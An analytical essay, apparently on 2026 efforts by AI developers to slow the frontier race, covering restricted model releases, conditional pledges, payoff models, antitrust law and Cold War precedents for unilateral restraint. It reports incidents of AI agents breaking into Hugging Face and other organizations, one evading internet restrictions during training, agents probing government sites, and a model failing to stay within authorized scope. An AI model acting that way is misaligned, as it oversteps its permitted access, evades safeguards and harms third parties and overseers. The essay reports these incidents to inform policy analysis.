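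In the autumn, Chinese developers began to limit what they released. Alibaba released the latest version of its main model, Qwen, without the weights, so users could no longer download the full version. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive abilities of their new models before release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) connects these decisions to a government proposal, published in October, to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also said that models would soon be able to do real harm.

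The timing suggests that the Chinese government influenced these releases more than Anthropic did. They came seven months after the Mythos announcement but only weeks after the draft ban. Moonshot had released downloadable weights for an earlier model, Kimi K3, as recently as July. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, because it is easier to charge for a model that customers can't run themselves.

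Anthropic soon loosened its own restriction. On June 2, it gave about 150 more organizations access to Mythos Preview. The same month, it released another model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that blocked hacking. In effect, it now restricted what most people could do with its best models rather than who could use them. *Code-Augur* (2026), which presents a tool for finding software flaws, objects that the safeguards prevent any security research with Fable. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, which also cover a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

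OpenAI similarly opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the Red tier on the day it gave a few customers GPT-6 Cyber, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Both companies keep their newest hacking abilities for a small group, then widen access to them as they build stronger ones. They can do this indefinitely without slowing AI development.

Restricted release spread in 2026, but probably mostly for reasons other than reassuring rivals. Apart from Argon's, the restrictions apply mainly to hacking abilities, as one would expect if developers feared misuse, attacks by their own models or trouble with their governments. A developer that restricted its models to reassure rivals would have more reason to show that it had also slowed development.

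### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting access to one model protects defenders until attackers can get an equally capable one without effective safeguards. That model will most likely be open-weight (downloadable), because its developer can't withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier models from American developers. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

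If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. How much time this gives defenders depends on when they got access.

| Defenders | First access | Head start with a 4-month gap | Head start with a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | March | about 5 months | about 8 months |
| Organizations added in June | June 2 | about 2 months | about 5 months |
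| Chinese firms and independent researchers | none | none | none |

The launch partners gain an extra month because they were using the model before the announcement. The later group loses almost two months, a large part of such a short window.

These figures are only a rough guide. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, so the true gap could be longer. Mosk notes that Chinese models still trailed Mythos Preview during the study period, which ran until at least June. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which was released 100 days after the Mythos announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. But some of those models were newer than Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show exactly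 how far K3 was from matching it.

The restriction itself may lengthen the gap, because it leaves other developers less to distill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain K3's weakness on these tasks. The Chinese developers' decisions in the autumn could lengthen the gap further, whatever their motives, since attackers can't download a Qwen model if Alibaba doesn't release its weights.

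Better tools could also shorten it, because they can make up for a weaker model on at least some tasks. *Code-Augur*, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, took about two hours and $1.39 to find a flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered first. This is weak evidence, since it is only one flaw and the researchers already knew which program contained it. A leak could also end a restriction suddenly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

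Several months may not be enough to fix every vulnerability either. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. After Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 in November, though some of these may have been in code written since the spring.

The best closed models also keep improving while open-weight models catch up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, by the time an open-weight model matches a closed model 4 to 7 months older, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, so defenders need early access to those newer models too.

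The restriction gained Anthropic almost no time against rival developers. OpenAI had a model with roughly comparable abilities on the market in the same month, and it didn't need access to Mythos Preview to build it.

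## Pledges to slow down if rivals do

A developer that holds back alone can lose its lead to a rival that keeps racing. A conditional pledge limits that loss by committing the developer to hold back only if its rivals do too.

Suppose the payoffs of the assurance game in the first section now accrue every month for a year. Each developer gets 3 a month if both are cautious, 1 if both race, and 0 if it is cautious while its rival races.

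- A developer that races all year against a racing rival gets 12.
- A developer that promises caution whatever happens gets 36 if its rival joins in and 0 if it doesn't. The promise beats racing if there is more than a one in three chance that the rival will join in.
- A developer that promises caution only while its rival is cautious, and needs two months to notice cheating, gets 36 or 10. An 8% chance of a cautious rival is then enough.

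The condition also changes the rival's best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival gets 4 a month by racing past a cautious developer. If the developer stays cautious all year, the rival gets 48 by racing and 36 by staying cautious too, so it races. If the developer speeds up after two months, the rival gets only 18 by racing from the start. But a conditional pledge is weakest just before someone wins for good, because the developer has no time to respond. A rival that stays cautious for ten months and races in the last two gets 38 rather than 36.

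The pledge needs a trigger that both sides would recognize and a way for each to check what the other is doing. One side also has to go first, because two developers that each promise to slow down if the other does can both keep their promises without ever slowing down.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise commits OpenAI in advance to the pause from behind described earlier. However, OpenAI also says in the charter that it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, so the promise would apply only once it had failed to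 meet that goal.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the things that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) omitted it from the new guidelines in *Our principles*, published that April. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further, but he didn't say what would trigger them or offer to stop competing. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman didn't mention the charter, but he promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change.

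Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023 was stricter. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, regardless of what rivals did. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a narrower one, to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

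In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, to say that it may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

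| Promise | Trigger | What the developer does | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to building AGI first | Stops competing and helps | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Pauses training or delays release | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own safeguards | OpenAI |
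| Anthropic, February 2026 | It leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Delays development | Anthropic |

In every case, the company that made the pledge decides whether the trigger applies. No company appears to have publicly invoked any of the four pledges. In May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a danger threshold, it added safeguards and released the model.

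In its 2025 provision, OpenAI warns rivals that it will match their recklessness, which could in principle deter them. But a rival that releases a dangerous system has little to fear from OpenAI becoming slightly less careful unless it worries about the shared hazard, and a rival with that worry would probably have kept its own safeguards.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

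The company also had practical reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and it thought no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. It also commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

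Critics replied that the old promise had mattered most if rivals raced, which was the reason Anthropic now gave for dropping it. The possibility of a race was already well known in 2023. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic also had much more to lose by keeping the promise. In early 2025, it was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and close to completing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. A small company can sincerely promise to stop and then find the promise intolerable once it has grown. Rivals that saw Anthropic withdraw its best-known commitment have reason to trust its next one less.

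Anthropic's argument about lone pauses is reasonable, and making the leader responsible for slowing has some theoretical support. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits. But American developers are so close together that each could honestly say most of the time that it isn't clearly ahead. Anthropic could instead have kept the old promise, added an exception for reckless rivals and let an outsider decide when it applied.

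### From Davos to the July incidents

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei spoke favorably of a joint pause but gave no trigger or date for it. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as adding that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slow down.

In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The objection is strong. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33%. A pledge that required only the two closest rivals to slow down would have a 64% chance of taking effect, and it would expose Anthropic only to rivals that were further behind.

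The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for the missing machinery, but their signatures didn't commit their employers to anything.

That same month, developers began to slow down for another reason. Between July 11 and 13, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. A month later, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

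Each company paused because it found that it couldn't control its own systems well enough, not because the other was holding back. These pauses probably show how developers behave when the danger is concrete and could embarrass them, but they don't show that one developer's caution spreads to another.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

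He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever others did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

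Only the second and third steps limit speed, and both depend on others. Amodei put the evaluators first because any promise to slow down would be hard to check without them. Banks already work with government supervisors on site. Anthropic moved first on allowing observation and left slowing down for later.

He also said that pacing doesn't mean halting training, which makes his proposal easier for companies to accept but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can in principle see whether a training run has stopped, but a company could describe almost any schedule as taking "adequate time."

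Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so he may have been ready to agree before the essay appeared. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

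Musk later narrowed his support. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A pledge to delay releases quietly in this way would lengthen the detection lag.

Mark Zuckerberg dissented on September 15. He suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position has some merit, because nobody needs a pledge if each developer slows down when it is worried about its own model. But this works only if developers judge the danger well and count the harm they might do to everyone else. In Gan's race, each of three developers counts only a third of the danger it adds.

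The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were unhelpful. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, recounts that President Trump said no to a slowdown. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made this reading easy by also supporting tighter controls on chip sales to China. A Chinese developer that reads the plan as an offer of mutual restraint will notice that China is supposed to get fewer chips whether or not it slows down.

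OpenAI's largest pause followed within two weeks. On September 20, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

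OpenAI's own incidents explain its decisions better than a bargain with Anthropic would, although the timing could suggest one. At most, Amodei's essay may have made the pause easier to announce, since OpenAI's closest competitor had just said that slowing down was responsible.

### What developers had done by December

The clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's commitment is the use of embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI let evaluators in as well. But the commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company gives them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

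Amodei's explanation for such matching is competition for employees, which can influence rivals even if they don't fear disaster. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. This pressure also seems more likely to spread the use of evaluators than slower training, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals.

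Anthropic also slowed down on its own. It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, it won't use the model for research that would make future models more capable, but it may use the model for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

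Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The difference makes sense for a conditional pledge, in which a developer commits to a short wait alone and a longer one if others are bound too. One weakness of the waiting period is that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and much of what makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

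Amodei said that no incident or credible threat had prompted the six-week delay. Lotz reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It therefore differs from the summer's pauses and is the best example of a developer slowing down first in the hope that others will follow.

So far there is little sign that rivals have slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. Releases are an imperfect measure, because a company can ship models it trained months ago while slowing work on the next one. The delay also became widely known only on November 30, so rivals have had little time to respond.

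Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) notes that the new versions were up to 30% faster and cost 20% less through the company's standard programming interface. The price cut fits poorly with an effort to calm the race. But as Exame points out, Amodei had never proposed stopping all training, so the releases don't prove that he abandoned his plan. At the company's stock market launch on November 19, he promised not to give in to commercial or political pressure.

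Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors did see the delay as good for business, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic was sincere.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would do if its rivals all agreed to stop. At Davos, Amodei seemed to welcome a pause that included everyone. By November, he was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer matters because a company's pledge to pause if its rivals do means little if the company doesn't want them to pause.

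### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of oversight it asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
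- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee, also independent, that reviews the findings

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on speed. It doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a signatory may never learn how careful the others are.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because each developer still gains as much as before by finishing sooner. The accord could lower the risk if auditors persuade companies to put more effort into safety. The table shows what happens in Gan's three-developer race if all three put in more effort.

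| Share of computing power spent on safety | Share spent on capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. The model's formulas imply that the risk would fall by about 29 points, to 46%, if developers didn't respond by racing harder. Writing the accord into law would make the four layers compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

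Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold. Suppose all three developers have promised to cut capability research to the common rule's 0.06%. A developer that breaks its promise raises its expected payoff by 2.75% for each month sooner it finishes, mostly because it becomes more likely to win the prize. Its share of the extra danger lowers that payoff by only about 0.08%.

A milder promise is less tempting to break. If the three had agreed only to finish 12 months later than they would in a race, the extra danger would cost a cheat about 1.5% per month. That is still less than the 2.75% it would gain. (Gan doesn't report these costs, but they follow from the model.)

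Gan's conclusion about the accord is more convincing than the one about pledges. Developers in the model can't change speed later to punish a cheat, but a conditional pledge depends on that threat. With quick detection, a developer that cheated would get its 2.75% for only a month or two before the others stopped holding back. This objection doesn't apply to the accord, because companies that joined it made no promise about speed for anyone to enforce.

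### Who would gain from a slower race

A company that is ahead can call for everyone to slow down more easily than its rivals can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he made his proposal. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

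Others fear that the rules would shut out smaller companies. Fudenberg and Koh note warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so those companies would end up writing the rules. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say who would keep the regulator honest.

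A leaked draft of an AI bill gave the critics some evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that Anthropic's draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state regulation. By contrast, Amodei wrote in his November essay that any federal law should mostly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

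How much pacing helps incumbents depends on the rule. Audits and embedded evaluators have large fixed costs, which are harder for a small company to afford. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader and let followers catch up. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to keep companies in their current positions. In Gan's model, the common rule is defined as the one that maximizes the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. The critics are therefore right that incumbents could profit from a slower race. This is also one reason they might agree to one, and the public could still benefit from the lower risk.

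### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look similar. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down would also be delaying useful improvements, though they would argue that their agreement made products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement delayed an improvement that protected the public.

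Officials have left some room for safety agreements. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" analysis to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

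Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also argues that companies should work together on voluntary standards until laws are passed. Agreeing on testing methods carries less legal risk than agreeing on the speed of training, but the agreement on speed is the one that would slow the race.

Separate public promises avoid a formal agreement, but they may not remove the legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal that it would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. A cautious company lawyer would notice that an offer to train models more slowly has the same form, even though it concerns safety rather than prices.

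## Past races in which one side held back in public

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from agreeing to hold back. Several have done so, sometimes after one publicly held back first, and historians can now study some of these episodes from both sides. Scientists have also paused their own research.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, much earlier than American officials had expected. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to answer with an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

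The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise:

- Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb. They hoped to set limits on war "by example", and thought that American atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs anyway.
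- Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the president to condemn the weapon and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

The whole committee wanted a public statement. But its report also called for more atomic bomb material and for work on battlefield atomic weapons, so a suspicious Soviet reader might not have seen much restraint in it.

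The Soviet Union never received either offer. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commission told President Truman it could not settle the question itself. Truman insisted on keeping the debate secret. In a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, writes that Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not understand why Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant expected the Soviet Union to follow an American example. Bundy found that neither man ever gave a solid reason. By his account, the final meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he decided to go ahead. He announced the decision on January 31, 1950.

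The Soviet government had already ordered its weapons laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 16 months before the American advisers met, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. That autumn, the physicist Andrei Sakharov thought of the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) dates the high-priority program to after the atomic test of August 1949. The two accounts are compatible, since the 1948 orders were mainly for feasibility studies.

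American progress drove much of the Soviet work. The 1948 orders came after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered documents that Soviet leaders read as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its designers to build a hydrogen bomb. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes that Truman's decision and the later American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Americans knew nothing about the Soviet program until the 1953 test and assumed that it was going as fast as it could.

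American restraint might not have slowed the Soviet Union. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way. Holloway has similar doubts in *Stalin and the Bomb*, which Amok Dispatch summarizes. If they are right, the majority's plan would have failed at the second premise, because the Soviet Union would have seen the restraint but not believed in it.

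Fermi and Rabi's plan required less trust. Bundy points out that nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, so the pledge amounted to a test ban, which both sides could monitor from outside, without inspectors on Soviet soil. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that someone should have offered him this one too. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted it.

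The United States could also have held back without falling dangerously behind, even if the Soviet Union had cheated. The first large American thermonuclear explosion came in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision. If the United States had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken just as long, it would have reached the same point in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design. In the meantime, it would have had a much larger stock of atomic bombs. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that the advisers were basically right. Bundy finds the technical argument persuasive, but thinks no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had seemed to pull ahead after he had held back alone.

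Leopold Aschenbrenner has compared the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, because both greatly increase the power at stake. Fermi and Rabi's plan would be harder to apply to AI, because a thermonuclear test scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while a developer can train and test a dangerous model without leaving similar evidence.

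### Nuclear testing, 1958–63

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a long series of tests, so it was giving up little in the short run, while the United States and Britain had tests planned for that summer. Both countries went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after six months.

A joint halt to nuclear testing worked better than a unilateral one. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests once negotiations on a ban opened that autumn. By early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped, and none of them tested again for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors.

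The Soviet Union ended the moratorium at the end of August 1961 and gave France's tests, which had begun in 1960, as one of its reasons. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, and countries carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

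Each side could see that the other wasn't testing, but not whether it was preparing to test. An AI developer that promised not to start a large training run could similarly use the time to collect chips and refine its methods, then train a better model as soon as the promise ended.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to rebuild trust in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. It works as follows:

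1. A state announces a conciliatory step in advance and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own.
2. It takes the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. The step should be too small to endanger the state's security but too clear for the other side to dismiss.
3. If the other side reciprocates, the state takes a larger step.
4. If the other side exploits the step, the state reverses it. It keeps its means of retaliation throughout.

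A small step is safe, but an insincere rival can easily match it, so Osgood proposes taking steadily riskier steps. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance its rival is sincere. A sincere rival would match every step. An insincere one would match the first step half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third a tenth of the time. The state's estimate should then rise to 18% after one matched step, 47% after two and 90% after three. If the rival stops matching, the state has risked only its latest step.

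President Kennedy seemed to follow this plan in 1963. In a speech at American University on June 10, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and on July 2 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty before the end of July, and their governments signed it on August 5.

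Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and he judges that the approach worked. Besides the halt in testing, he lists reciprocal cuts in defense budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of material for bombs. He recommends a similar approach to the nuclear dispute with Iran.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni examined the same months in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) as a test of a theory much like Osgood's. He found that the Soviet Union reciprocated American gestures, and that relations improved before the two sides had settled any major dispute. The exchange slowed in the autumn, and Kennedy's assassination in November cut it short.

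Both sides already wanted a treaty, which weakens this reading. The United States and Britain had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis then frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was falling out with China. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since December 1962, so Kennedy was promising to continue a pause that had already begun.

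This objection weakens the claim that a gesture can change what a rival wants more than the claim that it can produce cooperation. If the two sides were in an assurance game, Kennedy's speech could have given them the confidence to cooperate. But the Soviet Union might have accepted the treaty that summer anyway, and one case can't show how much difference the speech made.

The treaty also left the arms race largely intact. By testing underground, the superpowers could avoid most of the radioactive fallout, which was a hazard to both, and still develop new weapons. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. AI developers could likewise agree to control one obvious danger, such as hacking, while their models kept improving as fast as before.

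Mauricio Baker compared nuclear arms control with possible AI treaties in a 2023 report on verification. He concluded that certain steps taken in advance could reduce the difficulty of verifying an AI agreement to a level that nuclear negotiators had handled. He focused mainly on AI systems that require thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could count. Large stocks of chips would be easier to check than the preparations of 1961, but inspectors would still need access to the chips.

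### Biological weapons, 1969–92

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, he did so just as the American program had succeeded after 25 years of work. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defenses.

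*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) explains that the Soviet Union also had advanced biological weapons by then. The Soviets had wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons, but in 1971 they agreed to a separate one for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but doesn't provide for inspections.

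The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization founded in the early 1970s. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

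Soviet officials had heard Nixon's announcement, but many didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their program better. He changed his mind after he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation at the end of 1991. Nixon could have made his announcement easier to believe by inviting such visits from the start, though defensive research can look a lot like weapons research.

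Soviet leaders might have continued whether or not they believed Nixon. If they thought the Americans were lying, they would have wanted to keep up, and if they thought the Americans were telling the truth, they could have seen an opportunity to be the only superpower with these weapons. Without inspections, they also had little reason to fear that the United States would catch them and restart its own program.

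The United States could accept this because it still had nuclear weapons. Its generals had never relied much on biological weapons, and American leaders had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that smaller countries could copy. Nixon's decision was probably sensible for these reasons alone, but it is poor evidence that visible restraint persuades a rival to follow.

Patell and Guest discuss a similar problem, how to prove that a country has no secret AI. Safety research on a powerful model may also look like work on its successor.

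### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts the following January.

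Bush's offer was well timed. Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup in August, and the country was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across it. Both governments feared that someone would lose control of them. By giving up American weapons first, Bush made it easier for Gorbachev to withdraw Soviet weapons to safer places without seeming to surrender.

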